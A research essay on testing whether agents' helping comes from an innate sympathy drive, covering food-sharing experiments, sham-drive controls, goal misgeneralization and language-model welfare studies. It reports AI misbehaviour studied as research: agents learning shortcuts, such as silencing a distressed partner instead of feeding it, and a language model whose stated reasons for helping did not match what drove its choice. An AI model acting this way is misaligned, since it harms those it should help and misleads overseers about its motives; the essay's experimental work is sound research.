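One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1, and Low energy stays Low until the agent gets food. The Possessor can EAT, which makes its own energy High, or PASS, which makes the Partner's energy High. The episode ends when either agent has been Low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

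The Possessor's reward depends on a number D that measures how far its body is from a healthy state. Yoshida and Man call D a "drive", but "deficit" is a clearer name for it here, because the innate drive under test is something else. The deficit is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when energy is High, and −ln 0.05, or about 3, when it is Low. The reward at each step is

r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁),

where β sets the scale. The Possessor gains reward when its deficit falls, loses reward when it rises, and gets nothing when it stays the same.

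The social drive adds the Partner's deficit to the Possessor's own:

D = D_self + 0.5·D_partner.

With β = 1, the Possessor gains 2.94 when its own energy goes from Low to High and 1.47 when the Partner's does. The researchers combined this drive with a second switch, which controlled whether the Possessor could see the Partner's energy.

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's deficit affects its reward |
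|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

They also built two larger worlds. In the grid world, five squares lie in a row, with the Partner trapped at the left end and the food at the right. The Possessor has to fetch food and carry it to the Partner. Energy is now a continuous number that falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The healthy value is 0, the deficit is the square of the energy, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. In the third world, both agents roam a two-dimensional field and can feed each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other brings it food, and accidents occasionally disable a healthy agent.

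### What the agents did

The result was the same in all three worlds, with 20 training runs per condition. Both agents survived for long only in the affective and full conditions. Agents in the other two conditions didn't learn to share, even when they could see that the Partner was starving.

The published survival figures come from a harder version of the grid world, in which the Possessor had to work out the Partner's energy from its "expression", a list of five numbers. Both agents used the same fixed random network to turn their energy into an expression. The Possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied it to the Partner's expression. For comparison, other agents used a decoder that kept its random starting weights. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals.

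| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, sees the expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, sees the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, sees the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at 0 and never eats reaches −1 after 334 steps, so the cognitive agents' scores are about what we would expect if they gave the Partner almost nothing.

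### Checking the world for hidden payoffs

The food-sharing world meets most of the criteria in the earlier checklist. The Partner can't repay or punish anyone, no third agent is watching, and PASS doesn't raise the Possessor's energy. But the episode ends if the Partner dies, which can give a selfish agent a strong reason to keep the Partner alive.

Here it doesn't, because of the form of the reward. Yoshida and Man argue that a selfish Possessor should always EAT because PASS risks letting its own energy drop. They don't calculate what a longer episode is worth, but their published settings are enough to do so. Most of the terms in the discounted sum of rewards nearly cancel, much as they do in potential-based shaping. What remains is

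return = β(D₀ − D̄),

where D₀ is the starting deficit and D̄ is a discounted average of all later ones. If the episode ends, the last deficit counts as though it lasted forever. A Possessor that starts High and always eats has a constant deficit, so its return is zero whether the episode lasts 20 steps or 2,000. It gains nothing by keeping the Partner alive.

A small change to the reward would have ruined the test by giving selfish agents a good reason to share. Suppose the Possessor instead earned 1 for every step the episode continued, with the same discount factor of 0.99. If the Partner started High and never got food, it would take ten steps on average to become Low and ten more to die, and the Possessor's return would be about 18. The Possessor could earn up to 100 by sharing. The four conditions might then have looked much more alike.

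The cognitive condition also tests this question experimentally. Its agents can see the Partner's energy but have the same reward as selfish agents, so seeing it gives them no new reason to share. But if keeping the Partner alive benefited the agents themselves in this environment, this information would help them feed it at the right time. Their failure to share is therefore evidence that there is no such benefit, although they could also have missed one that was hard to discover.

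The same arithmetic shows that the Possessor loses almost nothing by sharing. If a High Possessor chooses PASS, it has a 10% chance of losing 2.94, which it can regain one step later by eating. After discounting, the expected loss is about 0.003. With a weight of 0.5, feeding a Low Partner once is worth about 0.135, because the gain of 1.47 is followed by an equal loss ten steps later on average. A weight of about 0.01 should be enough to make an ideal agent share. The experiment therefore shows that the coupling can produce sharing, but not that it could outweigh a serious sacrifice.

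The two-dimensional world is harder to clear. Each agent has a 0.0005 chance of an accident per step while both can move, which amounts to about 0.05 accidents after discounting. An accident costs a healthy agent 49 units of reward at once, so the expected loss is about 2.5. A partner that brings food afterwards lets the agent recover much of it. A selfish agent could therefore gain by keeping the other alive, provided the other would return the favour. The selfish agents didn't learn to do this, but the payoff could have helped sustain sharing among the agents with the drive. (All agents in that world also shared one network, which is a separate problem.)

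### A version in which sharing has a real cost

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) rebuilt the food-sharing test with a hand-written controller that plans ahead but doesn't learn. To prevent hidden incentives, Sanyal didn't let the Partner's death end the other agent's episode. In the simpler of two worlds, the Possessor chooses once whether to eat the food or pass it to the Partner. Without coupling, it eats the food and ends with energy of 0.79, while the Partner ends with 0.19. With strong coupling, it passes the food and ends with 0.54, while the Partner ends with 0.44.

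The controller switched from eating to passing at a coupling weight of about 0.91. Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 would have had no visible effect in this test, even though it was far more than their own world required. The exact threshold depends on settings Sanyal chose by hand, but the contrast shows why a drive's weight means little unless we also know how much an agent loses by helping.

In the other world, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to the other. When the agents used energy slowly, the controller rescued the Partner at every tested weight from 0.25 to 1. When they used energy faster, it didn't rescue the Partner at any weight. The faster-burning agents also had less energy and time for a rescue, so these failures don't show that the coupling had no influence. An experimenter can script a rescue to check whether one is possible.

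### Gifts, need and survival

Affective agents can't see the Partner's energy, so they feed it whether or not it needs food. In the food-sharing world, they passed food often and kept the Partner oversupplied. Full agents passed food mostly when the Partner was Low.

Ranking these agents by how often they pass food would put them in the wrong order. A Possessor that can't see the Partner does well by alternating between EAT and PASS, so it passes food on about half of all steps. One that can see the Partner needs to pass food only after the Partner's energy drops, which happens on roughly one step in eleven, so it gives about a fifth as often.

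Counting only gifts to a Low Partner can also mislead. Affective agents made about as few of these gifts as selfish agents did, because their Partner was seldom Low. Suppose one Partner is Low for 50 steps and another for 900, and each gets food on 45 of those steps. The counts are equal, but the rates are 90% and 5%. The better measure is the Possessor's rate of giving when the Partner is Low minus its rate when the Partner is High. This difference should be near zero for an agent that gives regardless of the Partner's state.

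Even feeding the Partner only when it is in need doesn't reveal the motive. In the altered world that gives a reward of 1 per step, a selfish agent that could see the Partner would also feed it selectively, to keep it from dying. The selfish agent could wait until the Partner had been Low for nine steps, whereas an agent with the drive should feed it at once. Both Partners would survive indefinitely, but the selfish agent's Partner would be Low about 47% of the time, compared with 9% for the Partner of the agent with the drive. The time the Partner spends in need can therefore distinguish the agents when group survival can't, as long as the selfish agent has some reason to delay. If it loses nothing by feeding the Partner early, it may also feed it at once.

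### The untrained decoder and the need for a sham drive

In the decoder experiment, affective agents with an untrained decoder couldn't read the Partner properly, but they still kept both agents alive for an average of 1,628 steps. Cognitive agents averaged 356 steps, and the improvement over that baseline was about 70% of what affective agents with a trained decoder achieved. Yoshida and Man did not expect this. They saw no such effect in the food-sharing world, and suggest that it may be related to energy being a continuous number in the grid.

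One possible explanation is that an untrained decoder distorts the Partner's energy without destroying the information in it. Suppose it halves every value. A Partner at −0.6 then appears to be at −0.3, with a deficit of 0.09 instead of 0.36. If a meal raises its energy to −0.5, the apparent deficit falls to about 0.06, so the Possessor still gains reward for feeding it, though only a quarter as much. A decoder that reverses the sign does no harm, because the deficit is squared. Other random decoders may barely respond to the Partner's energy, or make a starving Partner look healthy. The results varied enormously between runs, as we would expect if only some decoders worked by luck.

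Alternatively, any extra reward signal, even a meaningless one, might change how agents learn and so lead some of them to share. A control called a sham drive can test this. It has the same size and form as the real drive but receives scrambled or irrelevant information. If agents with a sham drive also share, their sharing doesn't depend on the real drive's information about the Partner. The untrained decoder is a poor sham because it may still carry some of that information.

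A better sham for the grid world would calculate the drive from the recorded energy of a Partner in an earlier run while the Possessor plays with its real Partner. The extra reward then has a realistic size and timing, but feeding the real Partner doesn't change it. The Possessor should still see the real Partner's energy if the agents with the real drive do. Otherwise the two groups differ in what they know as well as in what they are rewarded for.

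The Possessor could still influence the sham reward if the Partner's death ends the episode, because the recording would end too. When the recorded Partner is slowly starving, the sham drive penalises the Possessor at every step, so letting the real Partner die would stop the penalties. The episode should therefore continue after a death. The experimenter can then check the sham by copying the simulation and forcing PASS in one copy and EAT in the other. The total sham reward should be the same in both.

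Sanyal ran a similar test by feeding the wrong energy value into the coupling, and the controller stopped helping in both worlds. This shows that the controller's choices depend on accurate information about the Partner, but because the controller doesn't learn, the test can't show how an extra reward affects learning. (Sanyal uses "sham" for a different control, a mock intervention that leaves the coupling intact.)

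### What other shams have revealed

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) show how much a sham control can change the interpretation of an experiment. They trained seven agents in Commons Harvest with several social drives, and included a sham that boosts an agent's reward according to its own recent rewards and ignores everyone else's. The table compares the sham with selfish agents and with two kinds of benevolent agent, one using the others' true rewards and the other using estimates that each agent made from its own experience.

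| Agents | Apples and penalties, group total | Return of the poorest agent | Average step at which agents ate apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 27.9 | 46 |
| Control using only own rewards | 302 | 31.2 | 108 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 416 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 195 |

Agents in the control group waited more than twice as long to eat as selfish agents, which looks like restraint for the benefit of the group. Their poorest member also ended up better off than under any other method in the experiment. An experimenter who compared a social drive only with the selfish baseline could have credited the drive with similar improvements. Mohamed and colleagues therefore don't treat high scores on their welfare measure in this game as evidence of cooperation. The group totals are better evidence that information about others mattered, since both benevolent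 groups did considerably better than the control.

Language models need this control too, because training can amplify habits they already have. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when training rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the gains largely vanished on a newer test and describes a continuing dispute over their cause. One explanation is that the training method amplified a habit of reasoning in computer code. Another is that the model had already seen many of the test problems.

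Training could similarly amplify a model's existing tendency to share. If an experimenter rewards the model for a partner's welfare and it becomes more generous, the change may have had little to do with what the experimenter rewarded. Training another copy with the same rewards in random order would show how much of the change came from training alone.

### Crossing the drive with the payoff

The most complete version of the test runs a real drive, a sham drive and no drive, each in a world that rewards helping and in one that doesn't. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world would be easy to adapt, because adding a reward of 1 per step of survival would introduce the payoff. Their experiments cover the world without a payoff, with the untrained decoder as an imperfect sham.

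The running example, with a cost of 1 and a drive weight of 0.5, shows what to expect if agents choose somewhat at random, following the earlier formula with τ = 0.5. The sham has no effect in this example. The switching cost is the cost at which an agent helps half the time.

| Drive | Helps, no payoff | Helps, payoff of 2 | Switching cost, no payoff | Switching cost, payoff of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
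| Real | 73% | 99% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Sham | 12% | 88% | 0 | 2 |
| Absent | 12% | 88% | 0 | 2 |

The payoff doesn't weaken the real drive, which adds exactly 1.5 to the switching cost in both worlds. The helping rates nevertheless appear to show a large interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. The drive raises helping by 61 percentage points without the payoff but by only 11 with it, because selfish agents in the world with the payoff already help 88% of the time, which leaves little room for an increase. Experimenters should therefore look for interactions in switching costs, or at least choose a cost at which no group helps almost always or almost never.

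If the drive and the payoff still interact in the switching costs, the interaction may reflect how the agents learned. Suppose the drive adds 1.5 to the switching cost with the payoff and nothing without it. The payoff may have led agents to visit the Partner often enough to discover the drive's reward. That explanation becomes more likely if they keep helping after the payoff stops. If the drive adds less with the payoff than without it, the agents may have learned to pursue the payoff and paid little attention to the Partner's condition.

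The sham can also affect helping in only one of the worlds. If agents with a sham drive help more than selfish agents only when helping brings a payoff, the extra reward may have made them explore more and find that payoff. If they help more even without a payoff, either the sham carries information about the Partner or the extra reward has disrupted learning. In both cases, comparing the real drive with the sham gives a better estimate of the drive's social effect than comparing it with no drive.

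The crossed design needs more training runs than a simple comparison. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so measuring it as precisely as a simple effect takes twice as many runs in each group. Highly variable outcomes increase the number further. The confidence interval for the affective agents with an untrained decoder implies that the standard deviation of survival across runs was about 1,700 steps. With that much variation and 20 runs in each group, the experiment could easily miss an interaction of less than about 1,500 steps.

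### Comparing the drive's reward with the payoff

Another common check is to compare how much reward agents get from the drive and from the environment. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, used it in a model of reputation in Clean Up. Each agent earned reward for apples, plus an innate term:

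−α·max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β·max(c_self − c̄, 0),

where c_self is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group average. The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so an agent lost much more by cleaning less than the others than by cleaning more.

The model reproduced an experiment with 120 people. Both people and agents cleaned more when everyone could see who had cleaned, and they took turns. In the anonymous version, the program added substantial noise to the agents' information about one another's cleaning. The formula and its weights stayed the same, so this works much like a sham drive. But the noise also affected what the agents could see when choosing their actions, so the drop in cleaning could have come from the weakened drive or from difficulty coordinating turns. Adding noise to only the drive in one group and only the observations in another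 would separate these explanations.

The researchers then checked whether trained agents "live off" the drive, and found that the agents received significantly less reward from it than from the environment in both versions of the game. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the drive's reward can never be positive, while apples bring positive reward. But they also report that the drive's reward was small in absolute size by the end of training. They conclude that the agents didn't have a pure taste for altruism, and that the drive mainly helped them discover that cleaning was worthwhile.

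The small total rules out the possibility that the agents kept cleaning to collect large bonuses, but it doesn't show that they would clean without the drive. Suppose an agent could gain 0.2 apples per step by skipping its share of the work, but would lose 1 to the innate penalty. Because the penalty outweighs the gain, the agent keeps working and never incurs the penalty, so its total reward from the drive is zero. Without the penalty, it would have reason to stop.

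A stronger drive can even produce a smaller total penalty. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, trained agents to choose between a safe payoff and a lottery that could leave a partner with less. A guilt term penalised the chooser when the partner lost out after a risky choice. Raising the term's weight from 1 to 1.118 increased safe choices from 40% to 46%, and the total penalty fell from 3.1 to 2.9 because agents took fewer risks. The experiment used one training run per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain.

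The total can also overstate the drive's influence. If B always finds plenty of food by itself, an agent with a sympathy drive may get most of its reward from B's welfare even though it never helps and the drive has no effect on its behaviour.

The important quantity is how much each kind of reward changes when the agent acts differently. The earlier comparison between two copies of a simulation can measure this if the program records the drive's reward and the environment payoff separately. In the version of the running example where the environment doesn't reward helping, helping raises the drive's reward by 1.5 and lowers the agent's own payoff by 1, so it is worthwhile only because of the drive. For the reputation model, the equivalent test would be to force one trained agent to stop cleaning and measure how many more apples it gets and how large a penalty it receives.

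## Learned shortcuts that pass for concern

Even with a correctly written sympathy drive and an environment that gives no payoff for helping, an agent may not learn to attend to its partner's needs. The drive determines which outcomes earn reward, but the agent has to learn from experience what those outcomes have in common. If a hungry partner always shows the same cue, such as slumping, turning red, waiting by the door or crying, a rule about that cue earns exactly as much reward as a rule about hunger. The rule about the cue is a learned shortcut, and it fails when the cue no longer coincides with hunger.

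The controls described so far can't detect a learned shortcut. An agent that feeds whoever cries will share when p is zero. It won't learn to share without the drive or with a sham drive, and it gives mostly to partners in need, because those are the ones that cry. The drive did cause the sharing, but nobody yet knows what the agent will do when a partner is hungry and quiet.

### Ending the hunger or ending the noise

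Suppose B cries whenever it is hungry, and A loses 1 unit of reward for each step that B stays hungry. The program calculates this penalty directly from B's food level, so the drive is correct. If nobody feeds B, its hunger lasts ten steps. Feeding B at the start reduces A's reward by 1 and ends the hunger and the crying. In training, A can only feed B or leave it alone. Afterwards, the experimenter installs a switch that silences B, and pressing it reduces A's reward by 0.2.

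| A's choice | What A gets | What A expects if it has learned that crying is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −10 | −10 |
| Feeds B | −1 | −1 |
| Silences B | −10.2 | −0.2 |

A is trained only on the first two rows, where the columns agree, so more training in the same world can't separate them. An agent that has learned to dislike the crying will silence B and leave it hungry.

Whether A presses the switch at once depends on how it learns. An agent that plans ahead can press it at the first chance, provided it knows what switches do. A simpler agent, which has only learned what to do in familiar situations, has no reason to press an unfamiliar switch. Its shortcut shows up when B loses its voice, because A then walks past. So if an experimenter adds the switch and no agent presses it, the agents may still be using a shortcut.

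If A keeps learning, the drive should eventually correct the mistake, because A still loses 1 per step while the silenced B stays hungry. The first test should therefore run with learning switched off.

If the drive itself responds to crying, as Sympathy Reward might, the agent won't unlearn the shortcut, because silencing its partner, B, is then the best choice. A drive tied to the partner's internal state, as in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, avoids this.

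### An agent that followed its partner into losses

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with no social drive that learned a shortcut that looked social. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It earned reward for reaching the correct next sphere and lost reward for reaching a wrong one. In training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone, so it usually got the order right on the first attempt.

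For the test, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent still followed it and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake. Its reward had never depended on following anyone, although a side task in training required it to predict where the expert was.

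The agent stayed with its companion as the penalty for staying grew, because following had always been rewarded and it had never learned when to stop. An onlooker could easily call this loyalty, since accepting a penalty is usually good evidence that something other than the environment payoff is driving the behavior. Varying the penalty measures a drive only if the agent has already learned to take the penalty into account.

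*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the original paper on this agent, reports that it repeats even a wrong route after the bot has gone, which a liking for company can't explain. The paper leaves open whether the agent remembers a path through space or the order of the spheres. To find out, it suggests moving the spheres when the bot disappears but keeping their order the same. An agent relying on the path would then go to the wrong places.

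Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization when the reward is correct and the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation, but uses them for another goal that fitted the training just as well. They exclude simple breakdowns, such as when they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map, because that behaviour isn't evidence of its goal. A helper that ignores a recoloured partner could be pursuing another goal or could have broken down. To tell which, the experimenter should check that it can still find and carry food, and that a little further training restores the helping much faster than training from scratch would.

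Agents can also rely on a shortcut to different degrees. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept favoring shields over apples after the monsters were gone, though less strongly than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. Training helpers in short episodes, where the partner is always in trouble, may similarly produce agents that keep delivering food to a partner that has recovered.

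### How common the exceptions have to be

A learned shortcut can survive training even when some training cases separate it from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns nearly as much reward as "go to the cheese". They scale total reward to run from 0 to 1 and assume that training produces a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. They prove that a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can meet this standard if the two goals lead to different behaviour in no more than a fraction ε of the training mazes.

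In the crying example, suppose B is hungry but silent in 1% of the episodes in which it needs food. An agent that responds only to crying loses 10 in those episodes instead of 1, which lowers its average by 0.09. Training that stops within 0.1 of the best average would stop with this agent. If B were silent in 20% of the episodes, the average would fall by 1.8, which is well outside that margin.

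Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training situations by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the reward the best policy would have got in the same situation. The agent's regret is 9 when B is silently hungry and 0 when B cries, so a program that looks for high regret would keep presenting silent, hungry partners until the agent learned to feed them. They prove that an agent that nearly minimises its worst-case regret can't keep the wrong goal. In their gridworld experiments, existing regret-based methods were better than ordinary training at preventing the wrong goal, but sometimes still failed.

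The method suits tests of innate drives because the program can look up B's hunger and reward A correctly even in unusual cases. But the method can only choose among situations the simulator can produce. If the code plays the cry whenever B's food runs low, the search can't find a case where B is hungry but silent.

Language models that learn by reinforcement can pick up shortcuts in the same way. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 500 factual questions, which web search helps to answer, and 500 mathematics questions, which call for running code. They attached an irrelevant label resembling a web-index reference to every factual question. The trained model then searched the web on 40.1% of simple mathematics problems that carried the label, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy barely revealed the shortcut, at 83.0%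 with the label and 84.4% without it. Survival figures for a helping agent could likewise fail to show that it had learned a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably a cue accompanied factual questions. The cue was an instruction about answer format, and the test used harder mathematics problems. The cue raised unnecessary searches by 21.7 percentage points when the pairing was 100% reliable and by about 12 points at 80% or 90%. At 70% or below, the increase was at most 2.1 points. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

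The model learned shortcuts only for the tool it had learned to use well. Its answers to factual questions improved a great deal during training, but its mathematics hardly improved, and code-like labels on the mathematics questions had little effect. If helping works the same way, the agents that help most reliably in training most need testing for shortcuts.

Penalising the model for each search that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the shortcut. An experimenter could likewise penalise gifts to a partner that is already full, but this would change the drive being tested.

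### Setting the cue against the need

The experimenter can separate hunger from crying by testing A with partners that are hungry but silent and with partners that are full but crying. The last column of the table gives invented feeding rates for an agent that responds to both hunger and crying.

| B's condition | A responds to hunger | A responds to crying | A responds to both |
|---|---|---|---|
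| Hungry and crying | Feeds B | Feeds B | 90% |
| Hungry and silent | Feeds B | Ignores B | 60% |
| Full and crying | Ignores B | Feeds B | 35% |
| Full and silent | Ignores B | Ignores B | 5% |

In the last column, B's hunger raises feeding by 55 percentage points whether or not B cries, and B's crying raises it by 30 points whether or not B is hungry. Reporting both figures is more informative than deciding whether the agent "really" cares.

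The comparison is fair only if A can also tell whether B is hungry without relying on crying, such as by seeing B's food store. If crying is A's only evidence, a sympathetic agent should feed a full partner that cries. In the running example, A loses 1 by feeding B and gains 1.5 if B is hungry, so A should respond to every cry as long as more than two-thirds of them are genuine. An agent that can't see the store also can't notice a silent, hungry partner. Before the test, A therefore needs to practice reading the store in episodes where the store and the crying sometimes disagree. But that practice also weakens the shortcut, so the experimenter may test a more discerning agent than the one that came out of training. Letting A learn to read food stores while filling its own partly avoids this problem.

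A simpler test is to hide the cue. The experimenter silences B, hides its posture or moves it away from its usual place, then checks whether A still helps. If helping continues, A doesn't depend on that cue, though it may depend on another. If helping stops, A may have used a shortcut, or the change itself may have disrupted A's behavior.

The experimenter can fake the cue by hiding a loudspeaker in the crate that accepts food but is never hungry. An agent that feeds the crying crate is responding to sound. But a person who cares about others could make a similar mistake and run into a house because of a recorded scream, so A's behavior after it has had a chance to look inside the crate is better evidence.

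Changing B's needs can reveal a different shortcut. Suppose B is thirsty instead of hungry. An agent that has learned to hand over food will keep doing so, while one that has learned to attend to B's condition should bring water, provided it knows from its own experience that water relieves thirst. A stricter test temporarily makes food harmful to B. These tests require a drive that also responds to B's thirst or to harm, because an agent whose drive depends only on B's food level has had no reason to care about anything else.

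Changing B's colour or body shape tests whether A's helping depends on how its partner looked in training. If A stops helping, the cause may again be the drive rather than the learning. For example, if the designer follows Byrnes's proposal and triggers the drive through built-in detectors for faces and gait, a partner with an unusual gait may not activate it. The experimenter can check by logging the drive's output while B goes hungry.

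Each of these tests covers only the cues someone thought of. Sound, colour, posture, place and need make 32 combinations even with only two values each, and testing them all could still miss an agent that relies on a sixth feature, such as the time since the episode began. Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty that designers have to anticipate which variations will matter. Randomising everything the simulator can vary helps. The experimenter should also keep some variations out of training, because an agent trained with silent partners may just have learned a second cue for them.

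### Looking for the partner inside the network

Another approach is to check whether the agent's neural network contains information about B's condition. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula for predicting a fact from the network's internal activity. The experimenter records the activity over many episodes, fits the probe to B's true food level, and tests it on new episodes.

Researchers already use probes for similar questions. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes a driving network for its predictions about surrounding vehicles. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) probes language models for their opponents' strategies, private cards and hidden roles, using activity recorded just before the model acts.

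A probe can predict B's hunger even if the network has computed nothing about B. If B's food store is visible on screen, the probe may calculate B's hunger from the network's copy of the screen. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem in a box-pushing game by fitting baseline probes directly to the agent's observations. A probe on the network is good evidence that the network has computed something about B only if it does clearly better than the baseline.

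A probe can rely on the same misleading coincidence as the agent. If B cries whenever it is hungry in the recorded episodes, a probe trained to detect hunger may detect crying instead. The experimenter therefore has to fit and test the probe on episodes in which B is hungry without crying or cries without being hungry, which requires the same unusual partners as the behavioural tests.

Even a sound probe doesn't show that A acts on the information. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate an agent's beliefs about its own position, a key and a door, then compares those beliefs with its actions. To test whether A uses what it represents, an experimenter can alter A's network activity so that it represents a full B as hungry. If A then brings food, the representation probably affects its choice, although such alterations can push a network into states that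 never occur naturally.

A selfish agent may also need to track B's hunger, for instance if B's death ends the episode. Showing that A represents B's condition and acts on it rules out a crude shortcut, but the tests with drives and payoffs are still needed to establish A's motive.

### Language models that respond to distress

A language model may help others because it learned sharing from human writing, because its developers trained it to be helpful, or because the prompt asks for kindness. None of these is a drive in the sense used for reinforcement learners, and each can lead the model to help in response to a cue.

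*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five language models treat other models in seven settings, such as managing an assistant that has received hostile comments or sharing a queue for computing time. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 could continue its own task or abandon it to help a peer, whose message expressed one of five levels of distress. Claude kept to its task when the peer showed no distress or a moderate amount, and nearly always helped when distress was high. One quoted high-distress message also mentions being stuck for hours, so the peer's apparent need may have risen with its distress. Comparing responses to a peer that calmly reports a serious problem and a peer that despairs over a trivial one would separate the effects of need and distress.

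One experiment changed a partner's identity label while keeping the underlying model the same. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when it was labelled Opus 4.8, and to Opus 4.8 15% of the time when it was labelled GPT-5.5. The label had a significant effect, but the partner's actual model did not. Claude seldom mentioned identity in its explanations. It usually cited efficiency when it gave to partners labelled as Claude, and the need to focus on its own task when it refused others. Changing the cue is therefore a better way to find out why a model helped than asking the model.

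Claude also responded to a trade-off when monitoring conversations. It could step in when one agent abused another, but doing so left other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose. This result covers only the three of six conversations in which the number made a difference.

One would expect a concerned model to be sensitive to distress and to what it gives up by helping, but Cassel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that concern causes the help. They suggest that a general aversion to distressed-sounding text, human norms or a habit of helpfulness could explain it. An experimenter could test for a habit of helpfulness by giving a model the same situation before and after its helpfulness training.

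### Experiments that the model has already read about

Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, so they may recognise an experiment and produce the result their training associates with it. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited 42 studies that used groups of language-model agents to simulate human social behaviour. They could evaluate only 34 because the materials for the other eight were inaccessible. PIMMUR stands for six requirements: agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, keep memories and be unaware of the hypothesis; prompts should exert minimal control; and researchers should compare the results with real human data.

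The researchers showed each study's instructions to five models from 2024 and 2025 and asked what the study was about. On average, the models identified the experiment in 47.6% of cases. They also judged that 65.3% of the instructions steered agents unnecessarily. That figure may be too high, because the models often objected to assigned personality traits that human experts considered legitimate. It also measures steering in the prompt, which doesn't always determine the result.

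According to the paper, 90.7% of the studies broke at least one requirement. But the paper also lists three of the 34 studies as fully compliant, which would make the figure 91.2%. No whole number of studies out of 34 or 42 gives 90.7%, though the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

Zhou and colleagues then reran five of the experiments with these problems corrected.

| Experiment | Problem in the original | Result after the change |
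|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | The prompt told agents to show confirmation bias | The share of agents believing the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents knew all relationships, and models recognised the theory | "Balanced" groups fell from 61% to 34% |
| Passing a message along a chain | The prompt told agents to be as accurate as possible | The message lost its meaning faster |
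| Following the majority | The prompt listed how many others chose each answer | Agents changed their answers less often, and in some conditions hardly at all |
| Growth of a friendship network | The prompt listed how many friends everyone had | The network came closer to human data |

The second experiment gives the best evidence that recognition affects behaviour. It tested the theory that groups are stable when they are balanced, for example when the enemy of an enemy is a friend. In the original version, agents often cited the theory by name when they explained their choices. Hiding the experiment's purpose, with no other change, reduced balanced groups by 26%, while adding interaction alone had almost no effect.

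Other reruns are harder to interpret. In the majority experiment, agents had to infer others' views from a discussion instead of reading a count, so they may have followed the majority less because they were less sure what it was. The friendship network shows that better controls don't always make a social result disappear.

An agent may also be able to name an experiment when asked without acting on that knowledge. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) separates the two by running each game in four versions. The first is the standard form, the second has a new story and new action labels, and the third also shifts the numbers. The fourth changes the payoffs so that the familiar human result is no longer the profitable one. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player offers a split and the other can reject it. Normally a rejection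 leaves both with nothing, yet people often turn down low offers. In the fourth version, a player who rejects gets 40 points, so an agent acting on the payoffs should reject every offer below 40.

A helping test could use a similar reversal. The prompt would describe a partner that is better off if the agent keeps the food, perhaps because the partner must not eat before an operation. A model that still shares the food is following the usual pattern of such stories.

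### Moral conduct that costs payoff

Moral language in the prompt can act as a cue. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, measured its effect with MoralSim, which places the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game in business stories. In one story, two companies can train their products on data that respects or violates users' privacy. If both respect it, they split the new users equally. If only one violates it, that company takes 75% of them. If both violate it, a scandal reduces the number of new users to 60, which they split equally. If there are normally 100 new users, a company that respects privacy gets 25 fewer than it would by violating it when its rival respects privacy, and 5 fewer when its rival doesn't.

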